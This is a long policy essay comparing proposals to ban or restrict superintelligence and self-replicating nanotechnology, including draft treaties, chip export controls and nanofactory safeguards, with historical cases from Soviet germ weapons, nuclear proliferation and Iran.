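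By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models were already over the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues don't try to recall these models, because the weights of many are public. They restrict only large further training.

The limits on training would be hard to enforce without limits on hardware. Members would have 120 days to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors into facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running efficiently, they would need about a week to reach the lower training limit and about two years to reach the upper one, so somebody with a small hidden cluster could break the rules only slowly.

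The draft also bans research into better ways of training AI, though it acknowledges that banning research is normally a bad idea. The reason it gives is that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. Five more years at that rate would reduce it by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would then need about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level at which anyone would check. The research ban is meant to stop this decline, but it is probably the hardest part to enforce because, as the draft acknowledges, a new approach to AI might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

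States that stay out would find it hard to get the hardware. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them, and would also control sales of other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring, but the coalition could cut off that access too. Because members can have chips, even a government that does not fear superintelligence would have a reason to join.

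If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members of the agreement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or attack its data centres, but they could not take its territory or change its government. A member that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would still be open to attack if it resumed work on superintelligence.

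These terms would put a smaller renegade state in a difficult position, because it would have to make its own advanced chips or smuggle them in while the great powers tried to detect the effort. They would be much less effective between the two founders, the United States and China. The draft provides for inspections of suspicious sites, but only with the consensus of the Executive Council, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies, on whistleblowers and on the inspectors already stationed at declared sites. A member may use force without the Council's prior approval, but between these two that would mean one nuclear power attacking another. The American-Chinese part of the agreement therefore depends mainly on both governments continuing to want it, which depends on how seriously they take the danger.

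Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for all this does not exist and suggest starting with smaller steps. They also acknowledge that leaders may one day suspect a hidden project and have to either live with that risk or leave the agreement and build superintelligence themselves.

### Going first or waiting for others

Some campaigners for a ban do not want their own country to start alone. ControlAI, a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, call such a ban "unilateral disarmament". They argue that China would have no reason to stop, and that American companies would use their existing data centres, build new ones abroad, or put the money into better algorithms. According to Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, the early language model GPT-2 may have cost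 around $43,000 to train, and an equivalent model now costs about $73.

Leahy and Alfour propose agreements that take effect only when a critical mass of countries has joined. A government could then sign early without giving anything up, and would never be bound while its main rivals were free. This answers Merkle's point about the few who ignore a ban, provided that the critical mass includes everyone capable of building the technology. Leahy and Alfour do not say how many countries that is. The risk is that too few countries ever join. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until every state on a list has ratified it, and thirty years later some still have not.

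They make an exception for superintelligence itself, which they say a country should ban even if no other country does, because an uncontrollable system that could stage a coup threatens the country's own government. They object only to giving up what they call precursors, such as chips and today's AI models, which have military and economic uses. This position is consistent, since a country loses nothing by giving up a machine that would destroy it, but it is hard to put into practice. A government that bans only the final product has to know when a company is about to produce it, and Scher and colleagues think nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

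The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, goes further than ControlAI would. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying it. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

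The sponsors would make it American policy to seek international agreements, work with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Their summary does not make the ban or the pause conditional on other countries acting, so the United States would stop first and negotiate afterwards. A new cabinet department could easily take more than six months to get running, and Scher and colleagues think China would catch up after about six months of a lone American pause.

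The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, immediately objected that a ban in the United States alone would hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks (ITIF, 2026). That is a reasonable complaint about the pause on advanced AI, which has many other uses. It is weaker for superintelligence, at least if whoever builds it loses control of it, as some of the bill's supporters believe. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely outcome of current development is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Who is ahead matters less to someone with that view. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

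### Whether refusing rules keeps a country ahead

A government that rejects all of these proposals still has to show that racing makes it safer. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks it does not. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri argues that a country that drops its safety rules to stay ahead is assuming that a temporary lead will become a lasting one, that the rules slow developers enough to matter, and that being first adds more security than hasty, lightly supervised AI takes away.

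Abiri's best evidence concerns the first assumption. In a public ranking based on people's comparisons of chatbots, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, published research and open models, stolen secrets, and researchers who change jobs. If a rival catches up within months, a country that gave up its safety rules has gained a lead of only those months.

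On the second assumption, he argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though much of the research he cites is about environmental regulation. On the third, he expects unregulated AI to help propagandists and hackers first, then people who want biological weapons, and eventually to leave governments with systems they cannot control. Because each government relaxes its rules for fear of the other, both become more exposed to these dangers. He finds some of this loosening in China too, where regulators in 2023 dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI but kept strict controls on content.

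One reply is that Abiri's figures stop in early 2025 and may exaggerate how far China had caught up. Two models can both score close to full marks on an easy test even if one is much better at hard tasks. Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month lag suggests that a real gap remained. If Brose is right that better AI helps build still better AI, a lead of a few months at the right moment could matter a great deal.

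The best answer to Abiri uses his own evidence. If a rival can close the gap in months while America races, it can certainly do so while America stands still. Abiri is defending regulation, such as tests and disclosure rules, which a company can follow while it keeps developing. Even if he is right that such rules impose little burden, that does not answer ITIF's objection to a ban by one country alone. Each country may be safer when both have rules than when neither does, and still fear being the only one to stop.

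That leaves a joint ban as the natural remedy, but rapid spread is a problem for a joint ban too. The published methods and downloadable models that helped China catch up are also available to other countries, including ones that never sign. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on publishing new methods and training stronger models, which would leave less to spread. The ban could not undo earlier releases, and there will be more of those the longer governments take to agree.

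## The case for limited bans combined with denying access to others

A joint ban can fail if one capable country stays out. A third group of writers tries to avoid this weakness by letting most of the work continue. They would forbid only the most dangerous forms of a technology, regulate the rest, and deny the means of making the technology to anyone who rejects the rules. Drexler belongs to both this group and the opponents of bans, because he wanted ordinary people to have molecular machines that nobody could easily turn into weapons.

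An outsider needs a reason to develop a technology and the means to do it. The nanotechnology proposals are mostly meant to remove the reason by making safe machines cheap and plentiful. The AI proposals focus mostly on denying outsiders the most advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them.

### Machines with built-in limits

An assembler that can build anything can build weapons and more assemblers. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed limited assemblers, which could make only certain products. A limited assembler would be enough for someone who only wants a cheap computer.

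Inventors need to experiment, so he proposed sealed assembler laboratories for them, each about the size of a thumb and plugged into a computer. The user could build and test molecular devices inside, but only information could come out, and any attempt to break in would destroy the contents. Researchers could then learn what assemblers can do without having one outside the laboratory. But a design is information, so a user who perfected a dangerous replicator inside the laboratory could keep the blueprint and would then need only an unrestricted assembler to build it.

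Freitas and Merkle helped the Foresight Institute draft guidelines in 1999 and 2000, and set them out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. The most important rule is that nobody should make artificial replicators that can copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. This would allow a factory that copies itself indoors from special materials, but not a machine that could live on leaves and sunlight. Kurzweil, who opposed giving up whole fields, called this kind of rule relinquishment "at the right level" in an article excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Fine-grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*.

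Other rules build safeguards into the machine itself. A replicator might depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, or stop working after a set date. It would also store its blueprint in encrypted form. A small copying error in an ordinary blueprint may produce a slightly different machine that still works, from which others can evolve. With encryption, the same error garbles the whole blueprint, so the faulty copy does nothing.

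Under the guidelines, governments, companies and individuals that refuse to follow responsible principles should also, "if possible", be at a disadvantage in getting the technology and reaching its markets. Only people who have agreed to the guidelines should receive the tools for developing molecular manufacturing, though anyone could buy finished products that met the rules. This could work as long as those who comply lead in the technology and have something to withhold, but a renegade state that had built its own assembler would lose little by being excluded.

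The guidelines were also voluntary. Their first corporate supporter was Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that employed Merkle and Freitas. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safe nanotechnology, including encryption and who should receive molecular manufacturing tools. The final law called only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

Merkle contributed the broadcast architecture, in which machines do not store the instructions for copying themselves and have to receive them from a secure central computer. An escaped or stolen machine cannot multiply once the signal stops, whereas a single escaped bacterium can found a colony because it carries its own instructions. The design is a good safeguard against accidents but a weaker one against theft, because a thief who also steals the instructions can set up his own transmitter. The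 instructions are easier to guard in one place than in a trillion machines, but having them stolen would be worse.

### The controlled nanofactory

The fullest scheme of this kind comes from Phoenix and Treder (2003), in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*. They proposed a household nanofactory about the size of a microwave oven. Making something would go like this:

1. A designer assembles a product from ready-made blocks a thousand atoms on a side, several times smaller than a bacterium. A block can contain a motor or a computer but none of the machinery that places atoms, so nobody can design a new factory out of the blocks.
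2. Software checks the design for dangers such as too much stored energy. Officials examine the difficult cases.
3. A central library adds the approved design to its catalogue with a cryptographic signature and any conditions, such as a doctor's request for a medical tool.
4. The factory checks the signature and makes the product. It makes nothing that lacks a signature.
5. A permanent connection lets the controllers see where the factory is and whether anyone is tampering with it. If someone cuts the connection, the factory disables itself for good.

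The factory could also make copies of itself with the same limits. Phoenix and Treder wanted these copies to spread widely. They thought that once one nanofactory existed, a second, independent project would be far easier and far more dangerous than the original, and that people denied the benefits would create a black market. They took this worry about excessive restriction partly from Reynolds, who proposed avoiding a ban. They proposed instead to satisfy the demand before anyone set up a rival project.

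That removes the motive only for people who want approved products, not for a government that wants forbidden weapons. Such a government would still have to build its own factory or break the controls on an existing one. Phoenix and Treder acknowledge how bad that would be, since anyone who found a way to make unapproved products could build an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it. They say a factory might need an hour to duplicate itself. At that rate, with enough power and materials, one unrestricted factory would become 1,024 in ten hours and almost 17 million in a day. The controllers could not switch these factories off remotely, because whoever built them would have left out the remote shutoff.

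Phoenix and Treder thought that the controls could be "virtually unbreakable" and that a failed attempt to break them would lead to immediate arrest. In a renegade state, though, the police might help to break them. Merkle objected that a ban can be defeated even if it is 99.99 per cent effective, and this objection applies just as well to locks on a machine that can copy itself.

Whoever runs the library could shut down the factories of any country that had let its older industries close, and could decide which weapons their own side was allowed to make. Phoenix and Treder left the details of its administration to later papers. Their scheme restricts the public's use of the technology much more than the administrators' use.

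### An international inspecting body

Hughes thought bans impractical and voluntary rules inadequate. He welcomed professional codes as a first step that could gain time if the leading countries also limited exports. But he wanted international agencies that could inspect laboratories, check that governments were enforcing the rules, and punish refusal to comply with anything from economic sanctions to military force. He also wanted public money for defences, because companies earn little by preventing a disaster that may never happen.

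One of his examples resembles the controlled nanofactory but involves a machine that already exists. The Harvard biologist George Church had proposed that DNA synthesisers, which make genetic material to order, should carry electronic locators and be unable to produce dangerous pathogens. Manufacturers would sell them only to approved laboratories and register them with an international authority. An outsider would then have to build a synthesiser, steal one or get around its controls.

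Hughes admitted that inspection would be difficult. Dangerous work in biology or nanotechnology could fit into very small laboratories, and for AI he considered the idea of a "facility" completely irrelevant, so monitoring would have to extend across the world's information networks. His view of AI is about right for running finished models but too pessimistic for training frontier ones.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than the size of laboratories. Hughes noted that neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" in their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s, and that the United Nations had failed to make Iraq, Iran and North Korea cooperate. He expected the greatest dangers to come from secret military programmes and groups sheltering in closed countries, which are the least likely to admit inspectors. He dismissed bans as politically impossible, yet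 his agency would need governments to give up a great deal of secrecy and sovereignty. He replied that "we really have no other choice", which justifies trying but does not show that the agency would succeed.

### Advanced chips in exchange for safety rules

Governments are more willing to accept inspection if they get something in return. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes offering them access to chips. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether each country's regulators were enforcing them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. A country that lost access could regain it by correcting its rules.

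Belfield models his proposed agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars members from exporting nuclear material and processing equipment to countries without international safeguards. He thinks chips may be easier to control. Each good that nuclear suppliers restrict has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, almost all in the United States or allied countries. Stockpiled chips would not stay useful for long, because new ones quickly outclass them. The agreement would affect only about one chip in 400,000, so it would not affect phones and ordinary computers.

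The agreement would also address what Belfield calls compute havens. Like tax havens, these attract business with weak rules, in this case on training AI. Countries with stricter rules would lose investment to them and still face the danger from the AI built there. But if those countries withheld their chips, a developer who moved to a haven would have little to work with. This is a good way to deal with relocation, but it does much less to stop a country that can make its own chips from continuing development.

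To stop buyers from passing chips on, Belfield would give each chip an identity number and record its transfers, starting with reports from as few as six companies. Later chips could confirm their location by answering a coded signal. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that answers within that time is at most 150 kilometres from the sender.

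Belfield concedes that refusing to sell chips gives the refused country a reason to make its own. It also encourages smuggling and the search for methods that need less computing. He replies that America's existing controls have already created these incentives, and in 2024 he judged that Chinese self-sufficiency was years if not decades away. But CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that China's SMIC was already making 7-nanometre phone processors for Huawei, which were more advanced than the controls' threshold of 14 to 16 nanometres (smaller is more advanced). American officials had also underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Making phone processors does not prove that China can produce AI chips in quantity, but it suggests that refusal works best for a limited time.

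Denying a country computing power may only delay it, and how much that matters depends on the danger. By Scher and colleagues' figure, the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. As a rough estimate, a country held to a hundredth of the computing used for today's best model could therefore reproduce that model in a little over four years. By then the leading countries would have something better, so the controls might still preserve their lead. But if today's model can already help someone design a pathogen, the controls only postpone the danger, and the leading countries have to use those four years to prepare a defence.

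Countries may also resent the arrangement, as many resent the nuclear treaty for allowing only some states to have the bomb. Belfield expects complaints from large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He argues that his plan would treat China better than the current controls do, because China could earn access by meeting the standards. But China's rivals would write and judge those standards if, as he thinks likely, the agency consisted of American allies and left China out.

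The countries holding the chips could abuse their position too. Belfield compares three possible builders of the most advanced AI: private companies, a single national government, and an American-led partnership of allies and companies. He ranks the national project last for peacefulness and resistance to misuse, because rivals might respond with threats or a race of their own and the government could use the AI to undermine democracy at home. He prefers the partnership, in which several governments would share decisions, though he considers it the least feasible. It is unclear how firmly the allies could restrain Washington, since, as Belfield points out, some of the most important ones depend on the United States for their defence against China.

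### *Superintelligence Strategy*

Belfield's bargain is for countries that might agree to rules, which terrorists will not do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats terrorists separately from great powers. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They think the threat of retaliation can restrain a superpower, but they consider terrorist groups and "small pariah states" too unpredictable for that, so they want to limit what those groups and states are able to do.

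The proposal has three barriers. First, governments would license sales of advanced chips, record where each chip is, and send officials to check. The chips could also be made to stop working unless a digital permit is renewed regularly. Second, AI companies would guard their models' weights against thieves and disloyal employees, and countries would agree never to publish the weights of a model with the skills of an expert virologist. Third, companies would train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, filter prompts and responses, and check who their customers are.

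The chip controls are least useful against the smallest groups. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but do not expect them to eliminate those chips entirely. A reduction could stop a pariah state from training its own model. A terrorist cell, however, could buy or steal the few chips it needs to run a finished model, so its main obstacle is getting the model's weights.

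Hendrycks and colleagues would protect model weights from well-funded terrorists but not from the most capable governments. They think stopping those governments could take years of extreme effort. It would also mean driving out many of the Chinese researchers on whom American companies rely. If China steals a model, keeping it from terrorists will depend on Chinese security as well as American. They reply that China would have its own reasons to guard the model, and compare this with American help in securing nuclear and chemical materials in Russia after the Soviet collapse, which served both countries. The comparison is reasonable for a model that could help start a pandemic, since a pandemic would reach China too. It is less reassuring for a hacking tool that a government might give to a friendly group.

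"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff between the great powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. The paper argues that this standoff already exists, and that it answers the fear that the leading state will abuse its lead, because no state could expect to complete a bid for dominance undisturbed. For the same reason, the paper opposes an American crash programme to build superintelligence, which satellites would easily spot and China would have strong reason to attack.

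This deterrence depends on governments being able to tell what their rivals are doing. If they miss a dangerous project, they will not stop it, and if they mistake an ordinary data centre for one, they may start a war. Nuclear deterrence only requires a country to be able to strike back after an attack, whereas sabotage has to succeed before the rival finishes its project, and the rival can keep copies of its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that can check a site without revealing its secrets. Yet they reject a moratorium partly because nobody can verify one. If those inspections became possible, they would also make a moratorium more practical.

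### American chip controls at the end of 2026

The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration came fairly close to creating a worldwide system of conditional access. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled the export of some model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, also widened a scheme for approving individual data centres abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

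Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the old one, including the control on model weights. The new rule mainly covers renting access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still be able to use one in another country over the internet, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls "a path of least resistance" around the controls. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reported that concern had grown the week before the Bureau released the rule, after a scandal led Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to resign.

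Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials fear that buyers will divert them, though it exempts many American-owned buyers. The rule is interim, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

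However, the United States has not tried to cut China off completely. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a policy of selling China the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, and warns that this will help China develop better frontier models. But the sales could also reduce the risk, which Belfield concedes, that China will replace American chips with its own.

The November rule depends mainly on where a customer has its headquarters, not on how carefully it develops AI. It denies access, as Belfield's plan would, but omits the plan's offer of access in exchange for adopting safety rules. Because a Chinese company cannot qualify by adopting such rules, the controls give China a reason to make its own chips but not to make its AI safer.

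## What states outside earlier weapons and research bans did

Restrictions on germ weapons, nuclear weapons and some kinds of biological research have lasted longer than the American chip controls, which are too recent to show how outsiders respond when other countries hold back. The germ-weapons case comes closest to what Drexler and Reynolds feared, because a leading power gave up the weapons and its main rival secretly kept them.

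### Germ weapons after 1969

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stocks by 1972. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. The two countries signed the resulting Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

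The Soviet leadership had already approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, though none of its delivery systems could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. The likely targets were Europe and China.

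Reynolds and Kopel blamed this expansion on Moscow's expectation that the Americans would comply. That is possible, since the decision came two years after Nixon's announcement, but most of what historians know about Soviet motives suggests other reasons. The programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. By the late 1960s it was achieving little, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), and one of its scientists recalled that the military command considered closing it. Most senior officers preferred nuclear weapons. Soviet biology had also not recovered from Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed in place of genetics.

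Zilinskas credits much of the programme's revival to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who wanted the state to pay for genetic engineering. Former colleagues said he had no personal interest in germ weapons but knew the leadership would fund them. He supposedly remarked that nobody at the Central Committee would support ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

His military ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the programme and had to persuade colleagues who thought it useless. Zilinskas believes that Smirnov probably told them Nixon had lied and that the Americans had moved their programme into companies and universities. If so, the Soviet generals were trying to match an American programme they thought still existed, which is almost the opposite of what Reynolds and Kopel supposed. Nixon's decision may even have helped the Soviet sceptics, because it suggested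 that the Americans saw little military use in these weapons.

Reynolds and Kopel were partly right. Zilinskas also thinks that Soviet planners wanted weapons that their enemies did not know about and could not defend against, and that they expected to keep the secret. That expectation was reasonable because the treaty had no inspectors. Nobody can yet be sure of the motive, because the Soviet records of the decision remain secret and the scientists who later talked were not cleared to see them.

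The Americans had also fed Soviet suspicions. After November 1969, as part of an older deception campaign, a double agent passed on messages that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. Officials stopped this in mid-1971, after the National Security Council found out. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the messages did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. They may still have had a smaller effect. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that a history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same.

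The expansion, like the programme itself, therefore looks like a continuation of what the Soviet Union was already doing. Smirnov would have had a stronger argument for expanding if the Americans really had carried on. American restraint did not stop the Soviet programme, but it probably did not cause the expansion either.

Technical knowledge also leaked from the American programme, mostly before it ended. Leitenberg notes that almost every line of research in the expanded Soviet programme followed one visible in American work before 1969. Soviet scientists had learned about spreading germs through the air from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme. The US Defense Department carelessly published technical details of its germ bomblets in 1962 and 1972. This supports Joy's view that a country that develops such weapons ends up teaching others to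 make them.

The West learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after October 1989, when the director of one of its main laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but this did not end the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but in 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

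The end of the Soviet Union was also a good test of whether weapons work relocates, because many weapons scientists were suddenly poorly paid and had valuable skills to sell. Leitenberg reports that virtually no proliferation seems to have resulted. American and European governments had paid to convert many of the laboratories to civilian work, so displaced experts may stay where they are if someone offers them another job.

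American officials say that some countries still break the convention. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) reports a State Department finding that North Korea has a national offensive programme and has been able to make biological weapons since at least the 1960s. This is another case of a state continuing a programme, since North Korea started before other states stopped. The State Department report also raises concerns about Russia and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025). These are one government's assessments, and no neutral body can check them because there are no inspectors.

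The United States remained in the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, although Hughes wrote that it withdrew. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. In the transcript of his press conference that day, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he said that the convention's prohibitions still bound all 143 members. He argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Whitehair and Brugger, writing for the Arms Control Association, report that he also refused to endorse more talks on the same lines. Leaving the convention would have freed the United States to make biological weapons, but by rejecting the protocol it gave up only a means of checking on other members.

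### Nuclear weapons and the Khan network

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless efforts to prevent it succeeded. There were four at the time, and more than sixty years later there are nine (Allison and Herzog, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025).

Many countries that could have built the bomb decided not to. Sweden dropped its plans in the 1960s, and South Korea and Taiwan stopped under American pressure. Argentina and Brazil wound down their rival programmes around 1990. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia. No neighbour or rival took up the work because these countries had stopped.

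This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the objection because the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons. A country that broke the rules could not hope for a monopoly, and many of the countries that held back had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. If every nuclear power had disarmed in 1970, the temptation to cheat would have been much greater.

It also helped that the fuel for a nuclear bomb is hard to make in secret. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Allison and Herzog explain that making either requires large plants or gives off traces that inspectors and satellites can detect. The last stage, building the weapon, can be done in a small laboratory and is much harder to detect, so governments have concentrated on the fuel. Even so, inspectors largely missed an extensive Iraqi programme until 1991. Iraq had put more people and money into secret work after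 Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when it was already building a reactor that could produce plutonium. In the early 1990s, inspectors found that its declarations did not match their measurements. It froze its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States, left the treaty in 2003 after that agreement collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea kept pursuing a bomb after signing the treaty, and other governments knew this for more than a decade. They did not stop it, partly because a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery fire.

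Nuclear technology spread more through leakage than through relocation, and the best example is A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a legal European enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and used them to build Pakistan's programme. From the late 1980s he and a network of foreign suppliers sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received plans for a bomb.

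The first step was leakage in the usual sense, from a legal holder to an outsider. That outsider succeeded and then supplied others. Merkle's warning about the 0.01 per cent who ignore a ban is strongest here, because a single holdout can make development easier for everyone who comes later. But not all the buyers succeeded. Libya never got a working enrichment plant from its purchases, and it gave up the programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. It had the drawings and much of the equipment but lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by working alongside experts.

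### Iran and the use of force

Iran, Khan's first known customer, belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but hid much of its enrichment work until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent, a level suitable for power stations, and accepted closer inspection. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent normally used in bombs.

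Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites for 12 days in June 2025. The attack destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 12 June, the day before the bombing began, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency about another plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but had to cancel. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where this plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

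A second, larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel jointly attacked Iran. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war on 18 June, but the 60 days they had allowed for a final agreement ran out on 17 August. A month later, Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) described the fate of the talks as unclear.

The bombing seems to have stopped work at the sites it hit. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that his staff had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites since June 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But the agency has been unable to check what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope needed for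 a bomb. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, so Iran may have the material for about ten, if it can still reach the uranium and enrich it further.

Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). In October, Russia and China had tried to stop the Security Council from discussing Iran. Iran's top security official said in September that the country had not decided whether to leave the treaty, and that it still observed a religious decree against nuclear weapons issued by its late leader, Ali Khamenei. In November, Iran's parliament was debating withdrawal and a change of nuclear doctrine (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine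 and exit from NPT*, 2026).

Iran is continuing a nuclear programme that began with leaked designs. Other states' restraint did not prompt it, and two of the countries attacking it have nuclear weapons themselves. The bombing of Iran is also relevant to the proposal by Scher and colleagues to attack data centres as a last resort. Drexler thought that suppressing a technology by force would require conquest. The bombing shows that air attacks can close large, known sites without an occupation, but they can also leave the attackers knowing less about the rest of the programme. Inspectors could still measure Iran's stockpile before June 2025.

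### Cloning, embryo editing and mirror life

Scientists have also tried to rule out some research that has little to do with war. After Scottish researchers announced Dolly the cloned sheep in February 1997, dozens of countries outlawed human cloning. Several people promised to do it anyway. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced any evidence. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so human cloning is probably biologically possible, but nobody has shown that a human clone exists.

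Law cannot be the only thing holding back human reproductive cloning, because the United States has no federal statute against it. Demand is low, since most couples who want a child have better options. Cloning animals has led to many failed pregnancies and sick newborns, and a doctor who tried it in humans would risk a scandal. Outsiders seem to have had little reason to pursue cloning, and so far the work has neither relocated nor continued.

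Editing embryos' genes is more tempting, since parents might use it to prevent disease. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had altered to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. He had studied in the United States, but there is no sign that he went home to escape American rules.

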